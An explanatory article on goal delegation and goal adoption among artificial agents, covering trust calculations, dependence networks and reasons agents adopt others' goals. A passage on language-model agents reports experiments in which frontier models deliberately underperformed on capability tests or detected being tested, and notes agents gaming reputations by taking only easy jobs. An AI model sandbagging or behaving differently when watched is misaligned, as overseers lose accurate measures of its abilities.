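# Goal delegation and goal adoption as foundations of cooperation among artificial agents

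## What goal delegation and goal adoption are

Goal delegation and goal adoption are two attitudes that one agent can take towards another. An agent delegates a goal when it counts on another agent's action to reach something it wants. An agent adopts a goal when it pursues something because another agent wants it. Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rino Falcone and Rosaria Conte, researchers at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, built a theory of cooperation on these two attitudes in the 1990s. They meant the theory to explain how people cooperate and to guide the design of software agents that cooperate with one another and with people. Work on agents built from language models now draws on it.

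The theory developed over several years. Castelfranchi and colleagues published on dependence between agents in 1992, and Conte and Castelfranchi's book *Cognitive and Social Action* followed in 1995. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1996) presented an early account of delegation, *"On behalf of .." Theory of delegation and levels of help*, at a conference in Naples in September 1995. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) gave a fuller account in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*. They argued that the common description of a software agent as something that acts "on behalf of" somebody needs a theory of delegation. So does the idea of autonomy, they argued, because how autonomous an agent is depends on what another agent has delegated to it and how.

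By 1999, most multi-agent systems could already allocate tasks through an exchange in which one agent sends a request or an announcement, another answers with a bid or a promise, and a task changes hands. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi asked what each agent has to believe and want for that exchange to work. Most of the definitions below come from that paper. The *Introduction* to a 2012 volume in Castelfranchi's honour ranks the theory of trust and delegation among the Rome team's most influential contributions to multi-agent systems. The editors who wrote it are former pupils and collaborators, so the ranking is probably generous, but the group itself has kept using the theory, most recently for robots.

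### An example and the terms it needs

Suppose agent A must publish a safety notice in Italian by 18:00. A has the English text but knows no Italian. Agent B can translate the notice, and agent C can check the technical terms.

Here, an agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue its goals, based on its beliefs. A goal is a state of the world that the agent wants to bring about or maintain; A's goal is to have the Italian notice public by 18:00. A belief is anything the agent takes to be true, even if it is wrong. A plan connects goals and beliefs to actions. *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2023) describes a plan as a body of actions or sub-goals, with its preconditions, its constraints and the states it will produce if it succeeds. The body of A's plan is to have the text translated and checked, then publish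 it. One precondition is that the English text is final, and the deadline is a constraint.

An intention is narrower than a goal. To intend something, an agent must want it and also think that it can help bring it about. An agent can want fine weather tomorrow, but it cannot sensibly intend it, because nothing the agent does will affect the weather.

Cantucci and Falcone defend the use of terms such as "belief" and "intention" for software as functional description. Mental terms identify what controls a system's behaviour at a level where the underlying computation is unintelligible or irrelevant. On that reading, "B believes that the notice is urgent" describes a state of B that makes B prioritise the notice, however B's program stores it.

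Agent A depends on agent B when A needs an action or a resource of B's to reach a goal, or to reach it more easily. In the Rome papers, dependence is strong when A cannot manage alone, and weak when A could manage but does better with help. A knows no Italian, so it depends strongly on B. It depends only weakly on C, because it could slowly check the technical terms against a bilingual glossary itself.

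One agent can depend on another before either has noticed it. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, tried to show how existing dependence relations may produce new ones. For instance, if B cannot finish the translation without a list of approved terms that only C holds, then A depends on C for the translation as well as for the check. They also argued that if A depends on B, one can expect A to acquire the goal of influencing B, and B to have some power to influence A.

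### Delegation

Falcone and Castelfranchi define delegation as a case where agent A needs or likes an action of agent B and includes it in its own plan. A is then trying to achieve some of its goals through B's action. A is the delegator, and B is the adopter if it takes on the goal. The older papers call them "client" and "contractor".

A delegates a task, which the theory treats as a pair x = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should produce. The theory assumes that whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and that whoever delegates a result also delegates at least one action that leads to it, even without knowing which. For example, A may want only a correct Italian text and have no idea how B translates, but it has still delegated some action to B. Falcone and Castelfranchi write Delegates(A B x) for "A delegates the task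 x to B", and Adopts(B A x) for "B adopts the task x for A".

The most elementary form is weak delegation, in which A relies on something that B will do anyway. Suppose that B, for reasons of its own, translates every notice that appears in a certain shared folder. The English safety notice is already there. A asks nobody for anything and simply counts on an Italian text to turn up. For this to be weak delegation, six conditions must hold:

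- (a) A has the achievement of x as a goal: it wants the notice translated and wants the Italian text that results.
- (b) A believes that B has the power to achieve x.
- (c) A believes that B will achieve x in time. If B is the kind of agent that has intentions, A must also believe that B intends to do so.
- (d) A prefers to achieve x through B.
- (e) A has the goal of achieving x through B.
- (f) A has the goal, for as long as (e) stands, of not achieving x itself.

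The first four make up what Falcone and Castelfranchi call the potential for relying on B, which is A's trust in B. The last two make up the decision to rely on B. A can trust B without having decided to rely on it. At noon, A may want the translation, think B is able and likely to produce it, and prefer to get it from B, while still keeping other options open. A delegates only once its plan depends on B producing the translation.

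Condition (d) is largely a belief, although a preference seems closer to a choice than to an opinion about somebody. According to a footnote in the paper, preferring to achieve x through B means that A believes itself dependent on B, either for x or for some larger goal that includes x. A later paper, *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000), explicitly lists (d) as a "dependence belief", next to beliefs about B's competence and willingness. It also adds two beliefs that the six conditions leave out, that B will not change its mind and that B knows it can do the job. The later paper calls trust the mental counterpart of delegation and gives it a numerical degree.

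The second half of (c) applies only if B has a mind in the functional sense. A can delegate weakly to a device without one, such as a timer that publishes whatever is in the outgoing folder at 18:00. A then needs to believe that the timer will work, but not that it intends anything.

Much of the danger in delegation comes from condition (f), because an agent that counts on another to do something stops doing it itself. A loses nothing by this in the case of the translation, which it could not have done anyway. But A could check the terminology itself. Once it counts on C to do so, it doesn't consult the glossary, and if C never makes the check, nobody does. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe relying on another agent as a bet, in which one takes on a risk that one would not otherwise have run.

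### Adoption

Goal adoption describes the same task from B's side. In the 1999 definition, B has a goal because, and for as long as, A has it. *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* (Castelfranchi, 2009) makes explicit that adoption depends on B's belief that A has the goal, and that B takes on the goal so that A may achieve it. B's reasons may be altruistic or selfish, so a translator that works for a fee has adopted A's goal just as much as one that works out of kindness.

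This definition excludes some cases that look like adoption. Suppose B wants Italian readers to know about the hazard and would want this even if A had never existed. Then A and B have the same goal, and their efforts may fit together well, but B has not adopted A's goal. The difference appears when A withdraws. If A cancels the notice because the English version turns out to be wrong, an adopter that learns of this has no reason to continue translating, while an agent with its own wish to warn the Italians may carry on.

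An adopted goal lasts only while the adopter believes the other agent still has it, because that belief is the adopter's only connection to the goal. Without this limit, a helpful agent would go on producing translations that nobody wanted any more, and it would be hard to say how it was still helping.

The limit depends on what B believes, and that belief can be wrong in either direction. If A cancels the notice at 16:00 and B does not hear of it, B spends an hour on useless work. The opposite error is worse. If B wrongly concludes that A has cancelled, B stops, as the definition permits, while A is still counting on the translation and, by condition (f), has made no other arrangement. There is then no notice at 18:00, although neither agent has behaved badly.

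### One without the other

Falcone and Castelfranchi define delegation and adoption each as a set of attitudes in the mind of a single agent. The two are often parts of one transaction, but under these definitions either can occur without the other, even if the two agents have no contact.

The shared folder is an example of delegation without adoption. B translates whatever it finds there without knowing that A exists, so it has not adopted A's goal. If B skips the folder today, A is left without a translation, but B has not broken any commitment.

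Adoption can also occur without delegation. C notices that A is about to publish a technical text, guesses that A would want the terms checked, and checks them unasked. A has not planned on this and may never hear of it. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that in such cases A may have no plan at all, only a need that another agent decides to meet. They think a good software assistant should be capable of this kind of initiative.

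Two agents can hold these attitudes toward the same task without either knowing about the other's. A might count on B's habit of clearing the folder, unaware that B has somehow learned of the deadline and decided to help. B, in turn, might not know that A is relying on it. Unless they make an agreement, either could change course without thinking it had to tell the other.

### Exploiting, inducing and agreeing

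The 1998 theory distinguishes three ways for A to get a goal achieved by B. In weak delegation, A exploits what B is going to do anyway. In mild delegation, A induces B to want the result, without any agreement. In strict delegation, A reaches an agreement with B.

A small change to the example moves A from the first kind of delegation to the second. Suppose the English notice is not yet in the shared folder, and A puts it there because it knows that B translates whatever it finds. B still knows nothing of A or the deadline, but A has now caused B's action instead of merely waiting for it. If A instead writes to B, explains what it needs by 18:00 and receives a yes, the delegation is strict, because B has accepted the task and knows that A is relying on it.

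Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues (2006), in *Delegation and mental states*, a set of slides, have a homelier illustration. Gabriela may expect her flatmate to clean the bathroom, which is passive delegation, or she may force her flatmate to clean it, which is active. Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), in *Delegation and mental states*, a short paper that shares the slides' title, put the contrast into a formal logic of belief, preference and action. Both kinds of delegation require that A want B to bring the goal about, and that A not believe it already achieved. The difference lies in what A believes about its own part. Let N stand for "whatever A does now, the other agents will see to it that B brings the goal about", and let Bel_A mean "A believes that". Then, on top of the shared requirements:

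- passive delegation requires ¬Bel_A(¬N): A does not rule out that B will act without any push from A;
- active delegation requires Bel_A(¬N): A believes that B will not act unless A does something.

Active delegation also requires that A does not believe the goal will be reached regardless of what B does. If A believed this, it would have little reason to pick B.

Lorini and colleagues then prove that a passive delegator does not intend the result. In their logic, A intends a state if A has it as a goal, does not believe it has already been achieved, and believes it will not come about without A's own intervention. If A believed that no Italian text would appear without its intervention, it would also have to believe that B would not produce one unprompted, and passive delegation excludes that belief. For the same reason, a passive delegator does not intend that B act, whereas an active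 delegator does. So A wants the translation while it waits for the folder to be cleared, but it is trying to get B to translate only if it places the notice there itself.

Condition (c) of the original theory requires A to believe that B will deliver, while the looser formal definition of passive delegation requires only that A think it possible. The slides mention "some slight differences" made for the sake of the modelling, but this one matters when there is a deadline. An agent that stops looking for a translator because somebody might come along satisfies the formula but has very poor grounds for expecting an Italian notice by 18:00. The 1999 conditions are the better guide for anyone building such an agent.

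The logic also describes only the delegator's mind, so active delegation covers Gabriela's threats, A's quiet use of the shared folder and a polite request that B accepts, although B's position is quite different in each. An agent can also be induced to act against its own interests. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of Conte and Castelfranchi's book, notes that one agent can influence another to adopt a goal that is of no interest to it. To distinguish agreement from manipulation, we have to look at what B knows and has accepted.

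### The broad notion and the institutional one

In ordinary organisations, "delegation" usually means more than this. A manager who delegates the approval of safety notices hands over the authority to approve them, perhaps a budget or a password, and some responsibility for wrong approvals. Castelfranchi calls this the institutional notion in the 2009 chapter, and treats the Rome theory's notion as broader and more basic. In the broad sense, A has delegated as soon as it allocates part of its plan to B and counts on B to carry it out. In the institutional sense, A also empowers B to do the work and passes on resources, along with a duty that previously lay with A or the organisation.

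Suppose B's translation leaves out a warning. If A was only counting on B, A is still accountable for the notice to whoever ordered it. If A's organisation had formally put B in charge of Italian notices, with access to the publishing system and a duty to get them right, B would also be partly accountable.

The broad notion is useful because it covers cases in which nobody has conferred anything on anybody, and there may be many such cases among software agents that watch and use one another's output. However, it does not settle who is responsible for a failure. "A delegated the task to B" can be true even when B has no duty to A, no permission to publish and no knowledge of the deadline. Any duty or permission has to come from something else, such as an agreement, a role or a rule.

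### What the two attitudes can be expected to do

In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi (1997) considered delegation and adoption the basic ingredients of social commitment and contract, and through these of exchange, cooperation, group action and organisation. But he denied that cognition, communication and agreement are enough to model and implement cooperation. He thought a theory also had to represent structures and constraints that arise among agents without anyone planning them, such as dependence, his main example.

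A more specific claim, made in 2025 about systems of interacting AI agents, is that goal adoption explains how cooperation can begin but does not by itself provide scalable regulation. Regulation is scalable if the effort needed to keep conduct within acceptable bounds stays manageable as agents and interactions multiply. On this view, the missing element is norms, which are standards of conduct that apply to all agents of some kind or in some situation, whether or not they have agreed to anything with each other. A, B and C can manage without norms because A can write to the other two and ask. It is much less obvious that this would work for ten thousand agents made by independent builders, with some joining or leaving every hour.

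## Deciding whether to delegate, and to whom

At noon, agent A has its safety notice in English and six hours to issue an Italian version. Before relying on another agent, it must work out which parts of its plan it cannot do, or would do badly, and which agents can do them. It must then estimate whether those agents will deliver, and compare delegating to the best of them with doing the work itself or giving up the goal. Research on dependence between agents covers finding candidates, and research on trust covers estimating whether they will deliver. The comparison is mostly ordinary decision theory, though it depends heavily on the kind of task.

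### Working out whom one depends on

*A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks* (Sichman, Conte and colleagues, 1994) turned the Rome theory of dependence into a procedure an agent can run. Sichman and Demazeau later gave a fuller account in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2001). They had open systems in mind, where agents come and go and no designer can fix in advance who will work with whom.

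Each agent keeps a private record of every agent it knows about, including itself. The record lists that agent's goals, plans, the actions it can perform and the resources it controls. Entries come from messages, observation or inference, and any of these can be wrong. An agent might infer that somebody speaks Portuguese because they were born in Brazil, when they left at age one.

An agent with a goal first checks its own plans. In this theory, the agent is autonomous for that goal, meaning only self-sufficient, if it can carry out every action in at least one plan. If it has plans but cannot complete any of them alone, it is dependent and starts looking at other agents. Agent A depends on agent B for the goal if one of A's plans contains an action that A cannot perform and B can. Both autonomy and dependence are relative to what A believes.

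The agent stores the results in a dependence network, which branches from each goal to the plans for it, from each plan to the missing actions, and from each missing action to the agents that could perform it. In A's network, the goal of producing a notice in Italian leads to the plan "translate, check, publish", then to the missing action "translate", and then to B. If no agent present can translate, that branch ends in "unknown" and A treats the goal as unachievable for now.

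Two agents can depend on each other. Suppose B also wants the Italian notice published, but only A can use the publishing system. A and B then need each other for the same goal, which is mutual dependence. If B has no interest in the notice but wants a report that only A can write, the dependence is reciprocal, because they need each other for different goals. If B needs nothing from A, the dependence is one-sided.

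These distinctions help A choose whom to ask, assuming that agents do not help for nothing. Sichman and Demazeau rank mutual dependence above reciprocal dependence because in an exchange one side has to act first and hope that the other will do its part. They also prefer a partner that can see the dependence for itself. A tests this by repeating the calculation with the plans it believes B has, and if the result is the same, A expects B to need less persuasion. The best partner is therefore one with whom A has a mutual dependence that both can see, and the worst is one that could help but to which A has nothing to offer.

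Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, ran the procedure on a small simulated research laboratory. One agent wants to write two papers and review a third, but it cannot use the typesetting language LaTeX. While it is alone in the system, it chooses the review, its least important goal, because it can't achieve the others. When two agents that know LaTeX arrive, it switches to one of the papers and asks both for help. They refuse because it has nothing to give them in return, so it goes back to the review. Another agent then joins that knows LaTeX, wants the same paper written and has no plan of its own for writing it, and this agent agrees to help.

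The runs are demonstrations with a handful of agents, so they show that the procedure works as designed but give little evidence of how well it would do on a real problem. They also expose a weakness, because the program counted the paper as achievable as soon as any agent present could do the typesetting, whether or not that agent would agree to do it.

### When the two sides disagree about who needs whom

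The 1994 model assumed that any two agents hold the same beliefs about each other. Sichman and Demazeau (1995), in *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency*, relaxed this assumption and worked out some consequences of differing beliefs. d'Inverno and Luck (1996), in *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, objected to the original assumption and argued that a truly autonomous agent can never know another's goals and plans, only infer them from its behaviour.

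In one example, Mike and Aldo both want to translate a book from French into Portuguese. Mike can translate French into English and believes that Aldo can translate English into Portuguese. Mike therefore infers a mutual dependence and proposes that they share the work. But Aldo speaks no Portuguese and calculates that the dependence is one-sided, with Aldo depending on Mike. Aldo can infer Mike's false belief from the proposal and correct it in the reply.

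Agents don't discover all of their disagreements this way. Suppose B could produce and publish an Italian notice by itself, and A does not know that B can translate. A has no reason to write to B, and B doesn't need A. Sichman and Demazeau point out that in such a case the agents might never discover that one depends on the other.

In the 2001 account, an agent with conflicting information about another agent gives most weight to what that agent says about itself, then to its own inferences, then to its own observations, and least to what third parties say. The 1995 paper gives a good reason for caution about third parties, since somebody who tells Mike that Aldo can't speak Portuguese may be a competitor who wants to translate the book first. But the high rank of self-description depends on the model's assumptions that agents know themselves completely and never lie, and neither assumption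 is safe when the agents have different owners.

d'Inverno and Luck also thought that the model used the word "dependence" too freely. If A has one plan that needs B and another that needs C, the model has A depending on both, although A could do without either. They proposed that A depends on B only if every one of A's plans for the goal contains an action that B can perform and A cannot. This is an improvement, but it still gives an odd result when B and C can both translate. Every plan then contains an action that B can perform and A cannot, so A still counts as dependent on B, even though C would do just as well. What A needs to know is how much worse off it would be without B, and no yes-or-no definition can supply that.

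The mechanism is also limited to looking one step ahead. If B needs a list of approved terms from C before it can translate, A does not take this into account. Morgado and Gaspar (2000), in *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based on a New Approach for Coalition Formation*, explain that this limit is hard to remove because finding out whether any workable group of agents exists for a goal is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently as the number of agents grows. They propose that B adopt the translation as its own goal and find its own helpers, without A knowing who they are. This keeps A's search short, but A must now estimate B's skill in choosing partners as well as its Italian.

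### Estimating whether the other agent will deliver

To put a number between 0 and 1 on A's trust in B, Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply the strengths of A's beliefs about B's circumstances, ability and willingness:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Willingness is itself the product of A's confidence that B intends to do the task and A's confidence that B will persist. Suppose A is 0.95 sure that B can translate the notice well, 0.98 sure that B intends to, 0.99 sure that B will not change its mind, and 0.98 sure that nothing outside B's control will get in the way. Multiplying these four values gives A's degree of trust in B for this task, about 0.9.

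Multiplying the factors is correct only if they are independent, as the paper assumes, but they often won't be. For example, a fault in a shared server could take away B's opportunity to work and also lead B to drop its less urgent jobs. Falcone and Castelfranchi's later paper, *Transitivity in Trust*, uses a looser formula in which trust is an unspecified function that preserves the order of its components.

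Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that even if trust ends up as a number that works like a probability, A needs the beliefs behind it, both to arrive at the number and to decide what to do about it. They are replying to the economist Oliver Williamson, who had argued that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. Suppose A gives two translators the same trust value of 0.7, one because its Italian is weak and the other because it tends to abandon jobs. A glossary might help the first and a firmer agreement the second, but swapping these remedies would achieve nothing.

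This seems right, and it is the best argument for building the separate beliefs into an agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that delegators may decide differently in two cases with the same overall probability of success, depending on whether the doubt concerns the partner or the circumstances. That is plausible as psychology but weaker as advice to a designer. If A can't change the odds and the stakes are equal, it is hard to see why the source of the risk should affect the choice.

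A may also have to judge an agent it has never dealt with, on the word of one it trusts. Falcone and Castelfranchi show that trust doesn't automatically pass along such a chain. If a client trusts a doctor about medicine and the doctor trusts a mechanic, the client has no reason to trust the mechanic unless the doctor is also a good judge of mechanics. Even then, the mechanic's ability probably carries over from one client to the next, but the mechanic may work hard for the doctor out of friendship and not do the same for a stranger. A recommendation is therefore better evidence of ability than of willingness, unless the agent is motivated by something any client can offer, such as a fee.

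### Comparing the options

So far A has been unable to translate at all. Suppose it now gets a phrasebook of approved warnings, from which it can put together a rough Italian notice, and C also offers to translate. An agent in Sichman's simulation would not consider C's offer, because once it has chosen a plan it can carry out alone, it carries it out. But A's own notice may be poor, so comparing the options requires figures for success as well as cost.

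In this example, a correct Italian notice is worth 100 to A and a failure is worth nothing, so an option that succeeds with probability p and costs c has an expected value of 100p − c. The figures below are invented, and the last column adds a loss of 200 if a faulty notice goes out and readers act on it.

| Who translates | Probability of success | Cost | Value with no loss on failure | Value with a loss of 200 on failure |
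|---|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 0.6 | 10 | 50 | −30 |
| B | 0.9 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| C | 0.7 | 5 | 65 | 5 |

With no loss on failure, B is the best choice, although C is close behind. B beats A working alone if 100p − 20 is greater than 50, so p, B's probability of success, must be greater than 0.7. B costs 10 more than A's own work and has to be at least 0.1 more likely to succeed to make up for it. To beat C, which is both better and cheaper than A, B needs a probability above 0.85.

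A can also use these thresholds to decide when to stop gathering information. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that a delegator has enough evidence about a partner when another piece would not improve the decision enough to justify the resources needed to get it. If A's estimate for B is 0.9, another reference is useful only if it might lower the estimate below 0.85, since otherwise A would choose B anyway.

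With the loss included, the value of an option becomes 100p − 200(1 − p) − c, or 300p − 200 − c. Each additional 0.1 of probability is now worth 30 instead of 10, so reliability matters more relative to price. B's lead over C grows from 5 to 45. The probability that B needs to beat A falls from 0.7 to about 0.63, because a smaller gain in probability now offsets B's extra cost of 10.

A should be careful with that lower threshold. At a probability of 0.65, using B would be better than A working alone (−25 compared with −30), but publishing nothing would be better than either, because it uses no resources and misleads nobody. B is worth using only if the probability exceeds about 0.73. An agent can easily miss this if it compares delegation only with doing the job itself.

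An agent may need to consider more than expected value. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a limit on acceptable damage, which rules out any option whose worst outcome is too bad, however unlikely that outcome and however large the possible gain. If A will not accept any chance of losing 200, it must reject B despite the value of 50. Such a limit makes sense where a single failure would be ruinous. In ordinary cases it makes the agent reject many worthwhile options, because nearly every plan has a small chance of a very bad outcome.

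*Transitivity in Trust* describes a simpler rule, in which A trusts B with a task if the degree of trust exceeds a threshold. In the paper's illustration, the threshold is 0.55, so a trust of 0.6 is enough. All three options in the table would pass that test, including A's own work at −30. For simplicity, the paper treats the threshold as a fixed trait of the delegator that reflects how prudent or reckless it is. The example in the table suggests that the threshold should instead depend on the stakes and the alternatives.

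### What kind of task it is

The figures so far describe the agents, but the task matters too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven task properties that a delegator should consider. Several correspond to quantities in the table: how hard the task is, how serious a failure would be, how uncertain the conditions are, how long the work takes, and what money, tools and access it requires. Others are the legal and ethical constraints on the work, how much sensitive background the other agent must see, and how much success is a matter of taste. The remaining two, verifiability and reversibility, probably affect the choice of partner the most.

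Verifiability is how easily and cheaply the delegator can tell whether the result is right. Suppose A can pay 15 to have any translation checked before publication, and the check catches every bad one, so the loss of 200 never occurs. B's value rises from 50 to 55, and C's from 5 to 50. Because a check is worth far more with an unreliable partner than with a reliable one, Tomašev and colleagues say that hard-to-check work, such as open-ended research, calls for a highly trusted partner or expensive oversight.

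If there is also time for a second attempt, A now does better to try C first, the cheaper but less reliable agent, have the result checked, and turn to B only if C fails. If the two agents' failures are independent, the notice succeeds with probability 0.97 (0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.9). The expected cost is 30.5, made up of 20 for C and its check plus a 0.3 chance of spending another 35 on B and a second check. The value is 66.5, which is better than using B alone, with or without a check.

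Reversibility is the degree to which A can undo the effects of the work. If A can withdraw a faulty notice within minutes, the loss might fall from 200 to 20. Without any check, B is then worth 68, C 59 and A's own attempt 42, so a poor choice of partner does much less damage. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same reasoning to work already under way. If a reversible subtask fails, the system can automatically pass it to another agent, but if the subtask is irreversible and critical, the system should stop the work or bring in a human.

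Under their "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands over a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splits the task into smaller parts until each can be verified. This suits software, where each part can have its own automated test. It is less convincing for the safety notice, because A could verify every sentence of the translation separately and still publish a notice that sounds too mild to make anybody act.

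Delegating also adds overhead through negotiation, drawing up terms, checking and the delegator's own reasoning. In the example, an extra 20 of overhead would wipe out B's advantage over A working alone when failure carries no loss. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that delegators should skip the whole procedure for tasks that are short, predictable and unimportant enough, because organising the delegation may take more effort than the task is worth. They distinguish four options that differ in the resources they require and the confidence they allow: doing the task oneself, using a sub-agent whose abilities one knows fully, using an outside agent that has earned trust, and trying a new one.

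Their general framework has five requirements. The delegator should assess partners continuously, including their current workload, and not rely only on reputation scores. It should be able to change partners mid-task, allowing for the overhead of switching. The process should be auditable, so that one can tell incompetence from malice. Markets should match tasks with agents, since a central register probably wouldn't scale. Finally, the system should survive individual failures, which is less likely if everyone delegates to the same few agents.

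The framework is an untested design proposal, and some of its parts conflict. For instance, continuous assessment adds to the overhead that makes small tasks not worth delegating. The framework's main advance on the older procedure is that an agent can still change partners after work has begun. Sichman's agents looked for another partner only after a refusal or a correction, before any work had started.

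### How well language-model agents judge ability

All these calculations depend on A's probability estimates, which may be wrong if A is built from a language model. Citing studies from 2021 to 2025, Tomašev and colleagues report that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are factually wrong, and that reducing this overconfidence usually requires specialized techniques. They treat self-knowledge as part of the problem of trust, because a delegator has to know its own ability before it can decide whether to keep a task.

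In the example without a loss on failure, A keeps the translation for itself if it estimates its own chance of success at above 0.8. Its true chance is 0.6, so this mistake lowers its average payoff by 20 compared with delegating to B. With the loss of 200, A makes the same mistake only if its estimate is above about 0.87, but the mistake then lowers its average payoff by 80.

This is indirect evidence about delegation, because a model could be too sure of its own answers and still judge other agents fairly well. If A overrated every agent by the same amount, it would still rank them correctly as translators, but it would be too ready to publish a translation when it should publish nothing.

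Tomašev and colleagues mainly warn about how agents may misjudge one another. They borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in experience or rank between colleagues impedes communication and leads to errors. By analogy, a very capable agent may overestimate a weaker one's skills and give it a task that is too hard. The weaker agent may accept anyway, because models tend to follow instructions and to please whoever gives them. If so, A would learn little from B's agreement about whether B can do the task. The analogy is plausible, but it is a prediction about AI agents and not a measurement of how they delegate.

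Test results only partly solve this problem. The same paper cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which frontier models, in controlled settings, deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities or detected that they were being tested. A record of past work is harder to fake. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents build public reputations from such records and that each delegator decide how much reputation a task requires. They note that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs, so A would want to know how B has done on notices of similar difficulty. With language-model agents, A should probably give that record more weight than B's own description of its abilities, which reverses the order that Sichman and Demazeau recommended.

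## Why an autonomous agent takes on another's goal

Agent A has chosen agent B to translate its safety notice, but B has its own work and can refuse. If B agrees, it adopts A's goal, whatever its reasons for caring what A wants. A should know those reasons because they determine what A can offer B and how long B is likely to keep helping.

Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, separates the adopter's reasons from the adopted goal by describing a chain of four attitudes. B intends to translate so that there will be an Italian notice, which is the adopted goal. B wants the notice to exist so that A gets what A wants, which Castelfranchi calls the adoptive goal. B wants A to get this because of some further motive, which may or may not be selfish.

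### Three motives for adoption

An agent may adopt another's goal purely for the other's sake. Castelfranchi calls this terminal adoption, because the other's success is an end in itself, and thinks it is rare. Adoption is more often instrumental, meaning that it helps the adopter achieve a goal of its own. Castelfranchi's example is Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. The butcher still adopts the customer's goal, since he has to find out what the customer wants and provide it, even if he doesn't care whether the customer eats.

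In *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, Mohamed and Huhns give the example of feeding chickens, which serves the chickens' goal of growing and our goal of having more to eat. An agent can therefore adopt one of another agent's goals without caring about the rest.

A selfish agent can adopt another's goal, as a translator that works for a fee does, but an autonomous agent need not be selfish. Castelfranchi stresses that an autonomous agent is self-motivated, meaning only that it acts on its own motives.

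The remaining motive is cooperative and applies when the agents depend on each other. B translates because it also wants the notice published and relies on A to publish it. Castelfranchi concedes that this motive could be classed as instrumental, but he keeps it separate because B might be tempted to cheat in an exchange but not here, where skipping the translation would defeat B's own goal.

A can also use B's motive to predict when B might stop helping. An agent that works for a fee may leave if somebody offers more, or lose interest once it has the money. An agent that cares about A will probably continue until A has what it needs.

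### Adoption with and without a choice

In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) judge an agent's autonomy by where its goals come from. They start with objects, which have features and can perform actions. They call an object that serves a goal an agent, and an agent with motivations an autonomous agent. A motivation is a desire or preference that produces goals but is not itself a state of the world. For example, greed might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

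Luck and d'Inverno use the word "agent" for far more than systems that choose what to do. A cup becomes the agent of anyone who fills it with coffee, without any persuasion, because it then serves the goal of storing coffee. The cup has no beliefs about what anybody wants, so it does not adopt goals in Castelfranchi's sense, and Luck and d'Inverno too say that its user merely ascribes a goal to it.

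The only complication with a cup is that somebody else may be using it. If an office-mate is using it as a paperweight, a coffee drinker can ask her to release it, find a way to share it, or take it and risk a quarrel. A has the same options when it needs a formatting program that C is using. In *Sociological Agents for Effective Social Action*, d'Inverno and Luck call the use of such a thing an "engagement" and reserve "cooperation" for autonomous agents that adopt one another's goals. A has to know who else depends on a program before engaging it, while getting B's cooperation requires knowing what B wants.

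Luck and d'Inverno hold that an autonomous agent will help another only if this is to its "motivational advantage". One of their examples is a robot that fits tyres on a production line and has three motivations: achievement, hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres, but it generates a goal to recharge when its power is low and a goal to pause when it is close to overheating. Such a robot might therefore accept a request in the morning but refuse the same request, for the same reward, in the afternoon.

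Their formal condition is stricter than the phrase suggests, because the agent adopts a set of goals only if it knows of no other set that would serve its motivations better. If B can do only one more job today and C offers a better one than A's, B turns A down, even though A's job would also have benefited it.

One might object that the principle is empty, because Luck and d'Inverno's 1995 definition of a motivation covers any desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate or adopt goals. A wish to help others counts, so it is hard to imagine an adoption that serves no motivation. The principle would have more content if it excluded such wishes. Mohamed and Huhns report that d'Inverno and Luck said in 1996 that autonomous agents behave in a strictly selfish manner, but the 1995 definition does not require this. The principle is more useful as advice to a delegator to find out what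 motivates the autonomous agent it is dealing with. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) accordingly describes adoption by autonomous agents as a matter of negotiation or persuasion.

Researchers also disagreed about whether a benevolent agent can be autonomous. According to Mohamed and Huhns, Castelfranchi rejected universally benevolent agents as neither autonomous nor rational. They reply that benevolent agents decide for themselves to help, without a request or an obligation. Much of the dispute is over the meaning of "benevolent". The critics had in mind agents that accept every request, while Mohamed and Huhns mean agents that volunteer, and an agent could do either without doing the other.

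### Eight grounds for asking and agreeing

Dependence between agents explains exchanges well, but it doesn't explain why people on buses give up their seats to the elderly, or why nurses help doctors without bargaining over each task. Both examples come from Lopez y Lopez's doctoral thesis, *Social Power and Norms* (2003), which lists eight grounds on which agent A can expect agent B to adopt a goal. Each ground is both a power A can use and a reason for B to agree.

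| Ground | A's position | When B agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A can block one of B's goals | That goal matters more to B than the goals that helping would hinder |
| Exchange | A can achieve a goal of B's in return | The goal B gains matters more to it than the goals that helping would hinder |
| Support | A belongs to a group that B helps as a matter of course | Always, or only if the cost to B's own goals is low enough |
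| Reciprocation | A has helped in the past | Always, or only if the cost to B's own goals is low enough |
| Orders | A has authority over B | B wants to stay in the society |
| Punishments | B broke a norm and A may apply the penalty | B wants to stay, and the task is part of the penalty |
| Rewards | A kept a norm and B owes it the reward | B wants to stay, and the task is part of the reward |
| Social benefits | A norm makes B responsible for something that benefits A | B wants to stay, and the task is part of that responsibility |

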